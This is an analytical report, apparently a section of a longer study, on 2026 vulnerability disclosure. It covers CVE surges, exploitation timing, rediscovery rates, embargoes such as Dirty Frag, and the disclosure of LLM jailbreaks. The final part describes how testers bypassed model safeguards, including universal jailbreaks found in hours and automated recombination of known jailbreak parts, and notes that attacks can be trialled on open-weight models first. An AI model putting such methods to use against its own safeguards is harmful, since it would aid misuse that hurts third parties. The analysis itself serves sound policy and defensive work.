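The number of disclosed flaws rose abruptly in 2026. Lbath and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 CVE records from the past decade and counted 89,749 new ones from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated "critical" or "high" in severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. AI is an obvious possible cause. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool at all, so AI's real share could be much larger.

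A recent surge in disclosures did not bring a matching surge in attacks, which suggests that disclosing a flaw does not reliably attract new attackers. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the records of VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use. New CVE records rose 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but newly exploited flaws rose only 10%, to 495. That total was equal to about 1.4% of the flaws published in that half-year, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025.

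Attackers evidently had more published flaws than they wanted or could use. Bilge and Dumitras studied only flaws that attackers had already found worth using, so the average disclosure brings in far fewer new attackers than the increases they reported in 2012 suggest. The average may not be much help to someone deciding whether to publish a particular flaw, because the few flaws that attract attackers tend to give access to something valuable, and the finder can often see that in advance.

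Flaws that AI tools helped to find were no more dangerous by this measure. Garrity counted 1,061 of them, and attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. But many were only months old, and attackers often start using a flaw a year or more after its publication.

The speed of attacks is harder to interpret. Garrity reports that attackers had used 23.4% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025, which suggests that they were slower. But the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests that they were faster. The counts in the full version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), show how both can be true.

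| First evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

In 2025, attacks on 38.0% of the exploited flaws began within a month of publication. In the first half of 2026, the share was 38.6%. The median fell because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old when attacks began, not because attackers exploited new flaws much sooner.

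The rise in disclosures alone could cause such a shift. Suppose attackers start using 100 recent flaws and 100 old ones every six months. If disclosures double and attackers use the same proportion of recent ones, they will start using 200 recent flaws and 100 old ones. The typical exploited flaw will then be younger, even though attackers are no quicker to exploit any particular flaw.

Lbath and colleagues also found no noticeable change in the speed of attacks, using CISA's catalogue of flaws under attack. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Exploit code became public slightly later in 2026, after a median of five days, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

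The time makers took to fix flaws also stayed in its usual range, but there are signs of strain. In the most recent quarter, the Zero Day Initiative's median rose to 148 days, the highest in the series, though this covers only 28 flaws. A median of completed fixes also leaves out reports still waiting for one, so the backlog could grow very large before it showed in the median. Lbath and colleagues found that outside developers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk. Anthropic, for example, had sent 3,216 reports directly, and developers had fixed 165.

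Lbath and colleagues suggest that the pace of attacks may have stayed steady because defenders coped with the extra flaws, or because attackers are not yet using AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues record. Their attack data cover only flaws published up to mid-July, before the months with the most disclosures. The catalogues also miss many exploited flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its own decoy machines, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

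### Why the published figures conflict

Security firms' figures for the time between disclosure and attack range from months to less than zero. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring between different events.

Suppose attackers begin using a flaw on 1 March. The software's maker releases a patch on 10 March, the CVE record appears on 14 March, and CISA lists the flaw on 20 March. The delay from the patch to the first attack is minus 9 days, and the delay from the CVE record to the first attack is minus 13 days. The delay from the CVE record to CISA's listing is plus 6 days.

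| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | CVE record | First evidence of attack | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Rapid7 (2026) | Publication | CISA's listing | Median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days in 2025 |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA's listing, if within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023, about −7 in 2025 |

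Rapid7, a security firm, took its figure as a sign that defenders' time to respond had collapsed. Lbath and colleagues used the same CISA catalogue and found no trend. They left out flaws that CISA listed more than 90 days after publication, so that a few late listings would not raise the median. Their series also covers five years, while Rapid7 compared 2025 with the year before.

Lbath and colleagues quote the negative figure from *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The figure is a mean, so a few long-running secret attacks can pull it below zero. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus 7 days. Most of the decline in Mandiant's series, the drop from 63 days to 5, also happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

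An attack can precede a flaw's CVE record without being a zero-day attack. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws are disclosed in a public advisory, then attacked, and only later given a CVE record. If the advisory in the example above came out on 10 March and the attacks began on 12 March, VulnCheck would count an attack before the CVE record was published, even though the flaw had been public for two days.

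News reports add errors of their own. VulnCheck's January 2026 report found that attackers had used 28.96% of 2025's exploited flaws on or before publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. (The half-year report gives 28.93% for 2025, but its counts match the January figure.) The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) presented this as a share of all flaws, although the article itself described it correctly. The share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The magazine's article on the half-year report, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026), said attackers seemed to be faster than ever, but VulnCheck had compared the 80-day median only with 2025.

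VulnCheck's 28.96% is a share of exploited flaws only, and corresponds to 256 flaws in 2025. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new CVE records in the first ten months of that year alone, so the known cases of attack on or before publication amount to less than 0.7% of all flaws disclosed.

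## How long an undisclosed discovery stays secret

Keeping a flaw secret protects the people who run the software only until someone else finds it, and the first finder cannot stop others from reading the same code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had existed for years when a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it within days of each other in April 2014.

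The rediscovery rate is the share of undisclosed flaws that another party independently finds within a stated period. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied one collection of exploits and calculated rates of 0.87% over 90 days, 5.76% over a year and about 40% over 14 years. They warn that people who omit the period can use the same data to argue that rediscovery is either rare or common.

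### Exploits that a private group kept

Ablon and Bogart worked at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. The group had built the exploits between 2002 and 2016 and kept most of the underlying flaws to itself. To find the yearly rate at which other people found and disclosed the same flaws, they treated the collection as a stockpile whose owner checks it once a year and throws out every exploit whose flaw has become public. The median rate was 5.76%. The rate varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

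A secret can also lose value without anyone discovering it. Programmers had removed 21 of the flaws while rewriting code for other reasons, apparently without noticing them. The exploits for those flaws still worked on older versions.

A yearly rate can be turned into a half-life, the time until half the flaws are no longer secret. If others find a fraction r of the remaining flaws in every period of length t, the share still secret after n periods is (1 − r)ⁿ. It reaches one half after

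half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ (−ln(1 − r))

For 5.7% a year, this is 0.693 ÷ 0.0587, or nearly 12 years.

But Ablon and Bogart also measured lifetimes directly, and these were much shorter. They used survival analysis, which can account for flaws that were still secret when the study ended. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while another quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. The estimated average was 6.9 years. If the rate of discovery is constant, this means others find 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, of the remaining flaws each year.

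The two methods probably disagree because they count different exploits. The survival analysis used 127 exploits with a known starting date whose flaws were clearly either secret or public. The yearly percentages also included flaws that programmers had removed by accident and flaws of uncertain status, which enlarged the total without adding rediscoveries. Taking the median year also gives little weight to years in which many flaws became public. The 13.5% figure is a better guide to how long a flaw that stays in the code will remain secret, though people usually quote 5.7%.

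The difference between rediscovery rates of 5.76% and 13.5% a year could change a decision about disclosure. In the earlier example based on Rescorla's formula, disclosing a flaw in Microsoft systems reduced the expected damage if the chance of rediscovery over three years was above 32%. The lower rate gives a 16% chance over three years, and the higher rate gives 35%. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes that the second finder is an attacker, while RAND's data cover only finders who made the flaw public.

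### Flaws that two people reported

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched software makers' records for flaws that at least two separate parties had reported, and found 340 among 2,679, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but OpenSSL's records credit just one of the Heartbleed flaw's two finders, so they evidently miss some duplicates.

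These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels, some of which marked repeat reports from a single person or from Google's automatic testing system. Herr and colleagues then checked the records by hand, which lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each. The first version also suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-day vulnerabilities detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues dropped that calculation because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws it holds.

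The RAND researchers and Herr and colleagues studied different groups of flaws and different finders:

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 207 working exploits, many for Microsoft products | 2,679 flaws in open-source software, nearly all rated high or critical |
| First finder | A private group that kept the flaw | Anyone who reported it to the maker |
| Second finder | Anyone who made the flaw public | Anyone else who reported it |
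| Counting stops | In March 2016 | When the maker releases a patch |

Exploit developers may look for flaws that others will miss, and they often search by hand. People who report flaws to software makers often run the same automated tools on the same programs, so they tend to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues count such cases as rediscovery, which is reasonable because an attacker can run those tools too.

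Over a full year, the two studies are closer than their headline figures suggest, since 13.5% is within the range for Chrome, Firefox and Android. They disagree more about the first three months, when someone else reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. RAND's figure for 90 days is below 1%, and even an average life of 6.9 years implies only about 3.5%. Herr and colleagues specifically reject RAND's figure for 90 days, a typical disclosure deadline.

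In their own data, however, the rate fell over time. Others reported 13.9% of the Android flaws within a month. At that rate, they would have reported 83% within a year, but the actual total was 21.9%. Searchers probably found the easy flaws first. People also have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the count stops rising even if attackers keep finding the flaw in unpatched machines.

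Neither study can count people who find a flaw and tell nobody. If a spy agency discovers and uses one of BUSBY's flaws, that does not appear in RAND's data, and a criminal who finds a bug already reported to Google is unlikely to file a duplicate report. These secret rediscoveries matter most to the owners of vulnerable machines, and because the studies miss them, the true rates are probably higher than either study suggests.

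### AI tools that find the same flaws

Large language models (LLMs) may have shortened these lifetimes by helping many people find the same flaws. Most of the evidence from 2026 consists of remarks by volunteers and employees who maintain open-source software. Several shared their experiences that spring on oss-security, a public mailing list about security flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the same discussion, Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once.

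The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying. When the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported it, he learned that ten other people had done so in the previous six weeks. He asks how many more people found the flaw and kept quiet.

Such stories have their own selection bias, because people are more likely to write about a bug with eleven finders than about one with a single finder. The flaw also seems to have been easy to spot, and a public shop attracts many bug hunters.

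The company ROI AI (2026) wrote in the mailing-list discussion that it had sent a dozen reports to OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services, and that the project had not called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If a third of the flaws reported to OpenStack had several finders, as at Samba, the chance of no duplicates among twelve reports would be (2/3)¹², or less than 1%. Samba's rate may therefore not apply to OpenStack, or OpenStack's overloaded maintainers may not have checked all twelve.

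Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models offers mixed evidence on how often others find the same flaws. Garrity (2026) examined it in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about five months after the Glasswing project began. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, or about 9% of the 202 listed as fixed, if all 18 are among them. Some of these fixes may have been accidental, like the 21 in RAND's data. But the ledger marked only two of its 2,736 entries as duplicates.

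The low number of duplicates could mean that Anthropic's restricted model found flaws that public tools missed, an advantage that would last only until other developers matched the model. It could also reflect poor record-keeping, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice and the ledger's totals disagreed with those on the company's dashboard. Garrity expects more flaws to be fixed before Anthropic reports them. The company had counted 26,153 findings, about nine-tenths of which were not yet in the ledger, mostly because people had to check each one first.

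### Half-lives under different rates

The half-life formula puts the older and newer figures on one scale.

| Evidence | Share found again | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.7% in a year | Nearly 12 years |
| Ablon and Bogart, survival analysis | 50% in 5.07 years | About 5 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 9.5% in three months | About 21 months |
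| Herr and colleagues, Android | 20.2% in three months | About 9 months |
| Illustration based on Samba | One third in 90 days | About 5 months |

The last row is an illustration, because Bagnall gave no period for the Samba figure. If the second report typically had to arrive within two weeks to count, the half-life would be 24 days. If it could arrive within a year, the half-life would be about 20 months. The Chrome and Android half-lives probably understate how long flaws stay secret once they have survived the first few months, since those flaws are harder to find.

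Even so, the table shows why a 90-day embargo used to look safe. The chance that someone else finds the flaw during the embargo is about 1.4% if the half-life is 12 years, but one in three if it is five months.

Searchers who use the same tools may quickly find the same flaws while thousands of others remain, so fast rediscovery does not mean that flaws are running out. Investors who mine the same accounting database can likewise find the same signals, sometimes decades before a journal publishes them.

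### Dirty Frag

The most prominent broken embargo of 2026 involved Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take complete control of it. The public fix seems to have done at least as much as rediscovery to end the embargo, though many people took the case as proof that rediscovery had made embargoes useless.

According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two flaws to the Linux kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to a public mailing list. Kim was relying on a silent fix, a public repair that does not mention the danger. Jeff Kaufman's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes this as standard procedure for Linux. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did.

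On 7 May, Kim sent details of the flaws and an exploit to a private list for Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, under an embargo until 12 May. Someone else published an exploit for one of the flaws the same day. Kim then released everything with the distributions' agreement, although none of them had a patch ready. The Decoder reports that Microsoft saw attacks within 24 hours.

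The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to people who had discovered the flaw independently. But SiCk (2026), who wrote one of the public exploits, gave a different account that evening in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*. SiCk had seen another researcher point out that the public fix resembled Copy Fail, a dangerous kernel flaw disclosed the week before. SiCk then worked out the flaw from the fix and built an exploit, without any contact with the people under the embargo. Sam James (2026), of the Linux distribution Gentoo, welcomed the correction and said it showed how quickly people were turning fixes into exploits.

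Chen apparently rediscovered Dirty Frag, and someone derived at least one exploit from the patch. The difference matters because a shorter embargo reduces the risk of rediscovery, while keeping the fix private until everyone can install it reduces the risk that someone will derive an exploit from it.

It is often hard to tell whether someone found a flaw independently or learned of it from a public hint. On 15 May, a group called V12 published an exploit for a variant of Dirty Frag. In the mailing-list thread *Linux kernel* (2026), the developer known as Solar Designer suspected that V12 had drawn on an earlier public post that contained an exploit, but asked the group and got no reply. Some of the duplicates that maintainers count may also come from people who read the same hint.

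Kaufman tested whether AI models could have identified the Dirty Frag fix as a security patch, and three leading models all did. When given only the changed lines of code, one model rated the fix as definitely a security patch, another as probably one and the third as probably not one. Kaufman ran each model only once. The test included no harmless changes for comparison, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

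### Whether to keep embargoes

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, started a mailing-list discussion by asking whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with an LLM. Stanley (2026) later explained that OpenStack allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but that its procedures were "bursting at the seams" because of the volume of reports. Jacob Bachmeyer answered that an LLM would give similar results to anyone who asked a similar question, so maintainers should treat the flaws it finds as already public.

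Alan Coopersmith (2026) wrote that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's address system seem to agree. The developers of BIND, one of those programs, will now disclose each flaw together with a test that reproduces it. Their reason is that people can now find most of the flaws with LLMs, according to a presentation by Japan's domain registry, JPRS (2026).

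Secrecy also takes work, and maintainers spend much of it on invalid reports. According to *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), BIND's developers had sorted through 130 outside reports by 20 May and judged fewer than 10% valid. Handling reports in public lets more people help check them and make repairs. Kaufman adds that embargoes can make people wrongly think there is no hurry.

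Greg Dahlman (2026) objected that some AI discoveries are harder to repeat than others. One person may use a small model on a home computer to find a flaw, while Anthropic may spend tens of thousands of dollars on computing to find another. Dahlman also doubted that ending embargoes would speed up repairs, because each public disclosure interrupts developers who are already short of time. ROI AI argued that publishing the reports puts maintainers under more pressure and helps attackers.

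In the earlier model of attacks, this dispute depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw and how much sooner publication gets it patched. Publication multiplies the number of attackers by k, and attacks continue at the higher rate until a patch is ready. If publication also brings in helpers who finish the patch sooner, it reduces the harm only if it cuts the wait to less than 1/k of what it would have been. Suppose ten attackers already know about a flaw and 100 would use it after publication, so k is 10. A patch that would take 90 days in private would have to be ready in less than nine days in public. If 50 of the 100 have already found the flaw with AI tools, k is 2, and the public patch would have to be ready in less than 45 days.

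Several duplicate reports therefore don't justify treating a flaw as public. Even when three or four researchers have found the flaw, publishing it could do great harm if most potential attackers have not. Maintainers see the researchers who report a flaw but not the attackers who know about it, so they have to guess k.

A short embargo avoids much of the risk on both sides. With a half-life of five months, the chance of rediscovery is about 3% in one week and 6% in two weeks, compared with 33% in 90 days. The private list for Linux distributions already limits embargoes to two weeks. Kaufman favours very short embargoes, which should get even shorter as AI helps defenders write patches faster.

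Bagnall gives another reason to keep some secrecy, even for flaws that many people have found. LLMs make it easier to build an exploit from a patch, so it has become more important for everyone to receive the patch at the same time, at least as protection against unskilled attackers. How much this helps depends on how people install the software. Small programs update automatically on the workstations of Bagnall's colleagues, but some of these engineers seem to spend all their working hours planning OpenStack upgrades. A few days of secrecy may cover most of the dangerous period for software that updates itself, but an OpenStack operator may still be preparing the upgrade long after attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

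## What disclosure does to jailbreaks

A developer that hosts its own AI model can change it for all users at once, so a jailbreak could stop working within hours of becoming public. But developers often block only the reported jailbreak, and many similar ones still work.

### Why fixes are often partial

Developers can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a line of code, as they could with the FFmpeg flaw. They train a model on examples of requests it should refuse, but the tendency to refuse that it learns is stronger for some inputs than for others. A jailbreak is an input for which that tendency fails. Developers can train the model further or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous-looking requests and answers, but neither reliably stops every other input that would have the same effect. A classifier that blocks too much also stops harmless work.

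Anthropic met this trade-off in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's new public model, Fable 5, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of this and put export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

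The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks for Fable 5, and thinks making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and less about narrow ones, which unlock a specific task. It considered Amazon's discovery minor because much weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it says government testers also judged the safeguards very strong.

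Users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards altogether, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that this takes few resources. A published jailbreak makes less difference to these users because they can get the forbidden help without one.

### A published jailbreak and its class

Each jailbreak belongs to a class of inputs that work for much the same reason. A developer may block one of these inputs while the others still work. Success rates on published jailbreaks can then fall sharply even though new attacks have become only slightly harder.

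Suppose testers try 200 published jailbreaks of one class on a model, and 120 of them (60%) succeed. New jailbreaks of that class succeed just as often. The developer then trains a classifier on all 200, and afterward only 4 of them (2%) succeed, but 30% of newly written ones still do. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, an attacker needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, so the training only doubles the average for new jailbreaks, from 1.7 to 3.3. The 30-fold drop in success on the published set therefore overstates how much safer the model is against an attacker who writes new variants.

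A jailbreak's success rate can also appear to fall when the developer has changed nothing. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and people share the attempts that worked. If 1,000 people each try a different input with a 10% chance of success, about 100 of them succeed and may post their inputs online. When testers try those 100 inputs again, only about 10 work, so the success rate seems to have dropped from 100% to 10%. The same selection bias makes newly published stock anomalies look stronger than they are.

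Chen and colleagues found that unpublished trading signals lost about as much of their return as published ones. By contrast, published jailbreaks should lose more of their effectiveness than unpublished ones of the same class, because developers can train directly on the published examples.

For the same reason, a set of jailbreaks becomes less useful as a test once it is public. Developers may train on it deliberately, or it may enter a model's training data along with other text from the internet. Either way, a good result no longer shows how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack. Tests of what models can do have the same weakness, so OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, included unpublished biology questions when testing its GPT-5.6 models. FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation that tests safeguards, held back some attacks from the comparison of models it announced in *Introducing the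 AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But when tests are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the attacks were realistic or the grading fair.

### How quickly jailbreaks stop working

*Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of jailbreak sharing, traced jailbreaks from Reddit and Discord to other websites, where they appeared 23 days later on average. Some of those websites packaged jailbreaks with models and offered them as a service. People evidently thought the jailbreaks were worth copying after three weeks, but the delay does not show how many still worked.

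Some Discord users asked others not to post jailbreaks on public platforms, to avoid detection. A jailbreak for a hosted model is partly rivalrous. One user's success doesn't directly reduce what another can obtain, but heavy use attracts the developer's attention and may end the jailbreak for everyone. A spy can lose the use of a software flaw in the same way once less careful criminals start using it.

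*Rapid Response* (2024) tested how well defences adapt after a few successful attacks. The researchers generated many similar examples from those attacks and used them to adjust five defences. They then tested the defences against new attacks of the same type and against versions altered to imitate jailbreakers adapting to the defence. Most of the defences improved as they received more examples. The strongest defence gained the most from additional generated examples.

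Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. If so, disclosing a few jailbreaks can lead to their whole class being blocked, though attackers can then look for a different class.

The value of a jailbreak to an attacker depends on how soon the developer blocks it and how long the next one takes to find. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its defences every 24 hours, so an attacker might get only a few answers from each jailbreak. For example, an attacker who needs 100 answers and gets ten from each jailbreak must find ten jailbreaks. This takes 70 hours if each one takes seven hours to find, but less than two hours if each takes ten minutes.

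This calculation assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak within a day. Anthropic began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to help it find jailbreaks, though it says this causes real problems with customers. The calculation also assumes that finding one jailbreak doesn't help with finding the next. If all ten belong to the same class, the later ones may take much less time to find.

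### How much effort a new jailbreak takes

AISI's testers pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that the time varied enormously.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes for the older model | Over 7 hours for the newer model |
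| One model, different requests | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

AISI's testers broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but they had to develop their own for the newer one. Published attacks can therefore stop working on a well-defended model, even though experts can still break it. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

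Models have become harder to break, and AISI attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into their defences. Greater capability alone does not account for it. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

Testers continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop one that made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comply with every harmful cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. AISI had needed seven hours for the better-defended model in 2025, but that test concerned biology, so the similar times don't show that defences didn't improve.

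AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to its launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's report by the security company Penligent. Some took only hours to find, but the testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the need for expert labour.

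FAR.AI measured the cost of finding jailbreaks. It broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined the parts automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It counted an attack as working in a field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity, if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in that field. The cheapest attack that worked in every field cost $58 to find for Grok 4.5, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

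FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with AISI's success against GPT-5.6, because FAR.AI's program recombined popular techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones and had better access. OpenAI seems to have blocked much of what was publicly known without stopping jailbreaks in general. Outside testers also failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of testing before its launch (Insurance Journal, 2026).

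Published techniques can stay useful against weaker models for a long time. Some of the building blocks that worked in FAR.AI's tests came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try another.

Some jailbreaks also work on more than one model. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that then worked on the leading systems. Attackers can therefore make thousands of attempts on their own copy of an open-weight model, where no developer is watching, and use only the successful ones on a hosted model.

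### Whether to publish

Publication lets other developers copy a defence. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its tests belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already existed. Developers can also share this information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do so. But outsiders don't know how much the members share, and other developers may learn nothing.

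Outside scrutiny is another reason to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies grade reports themselves, often by secret criteria, and have an incentive to understate the severity of a jailbreak. But scrutiny doesn't always require publishing the jailbreak itself. Customers and governments could see from FAR.AI's prices which models are poorly protected, even if nobody published a working attack.

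Publication can also pressure a company that ignores private reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. A public post might have forced the company to act, but it would also have given the jailbreak to anyone who wanted such guidance.

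Suppose 20 people are misusing a jailbreak that the developer would otherwise leave unfixed for a year, and publication raises the number to 2,000. In the earlier model of attacks, publication then reduces harm only if the developer blocks the jailbreak within 1/100 of a year, or less than four days. A company that hosts its own AI model could block the published jailbreak that quickly. But readers could keep adapting the jailbreak, and some of the 2,000 would continue their misuse after the first fix.

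Publication may increase exploitation more for a jailbreak than for a description of a software flaw, because using a jailbreak may only require copying text. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a jailbreak resembles a ready-made tool. Publishing one helps novices most, since skilled attackers can find jailbreaks themselves, as AISI's experts did, often within hours.

Shared weaknesses and partial fixes also make it hard to decide when secrecy should end. A software embargo can end when the patch is out, but one company's fix for a jailbreak doesn't protect other companies' models, and the fixed model may still be vulnerable to variants. Researchers who wait until no variant works may never be able to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This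 seems the best policy for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Developers need working examples to train their defences, but they can receive them privately. The public mainly needs to know how serious the weakness was and how long the company took to respond.

Less dangerous jailbreaks need less secrecy. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four criteria:

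- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works for
- how easily they can turn it into an attack
- how easily they can obtain it

A public jailbreak gets the highest score for how easy it is to obtain, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. A zero would be too low if other people had independently found the same jailbreak and not disclosed it.

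If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the scale rates it as informational, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. Today the same jailbreak would be rated informational, because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore lose its value to attackers without being fixed, once other tools can do the same thing.

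### Where researchers can report jailbreaks

Many companies have no suitable channel for private reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, from model developers to makers of AI applications. They found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% had policies that mentioned AI risks. Among model developers, only 8% had no channel. But of the 11 vendors whose policies mentioned jailbreaks, just three accepted them as valid vulnerabilities.

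Google's policy excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because a full fix may be infeasible. OpenAI likewise said that problems with a model's safety are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Jailbreaks are hard to fix, but the argument about the user's own session is weak, because a user who obtains instructions for a weapon can harm people who have never used the model.

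OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Their bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks accept only selected researchers, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose a jailbreak without its express consent, even after it has fixed the flaw. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe way to report jailbreaks that involve these risks.

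After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a less restrictive programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, and they can tell other affected companies and publish the findings at a time coordinated with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk explains why Anthropic treats cybersecurity more openly than biology. But secrecy may also be more justified in biology, where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic.

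Researchers also face legal risk, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use. Some policies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. But if a policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not protect the people who report them.

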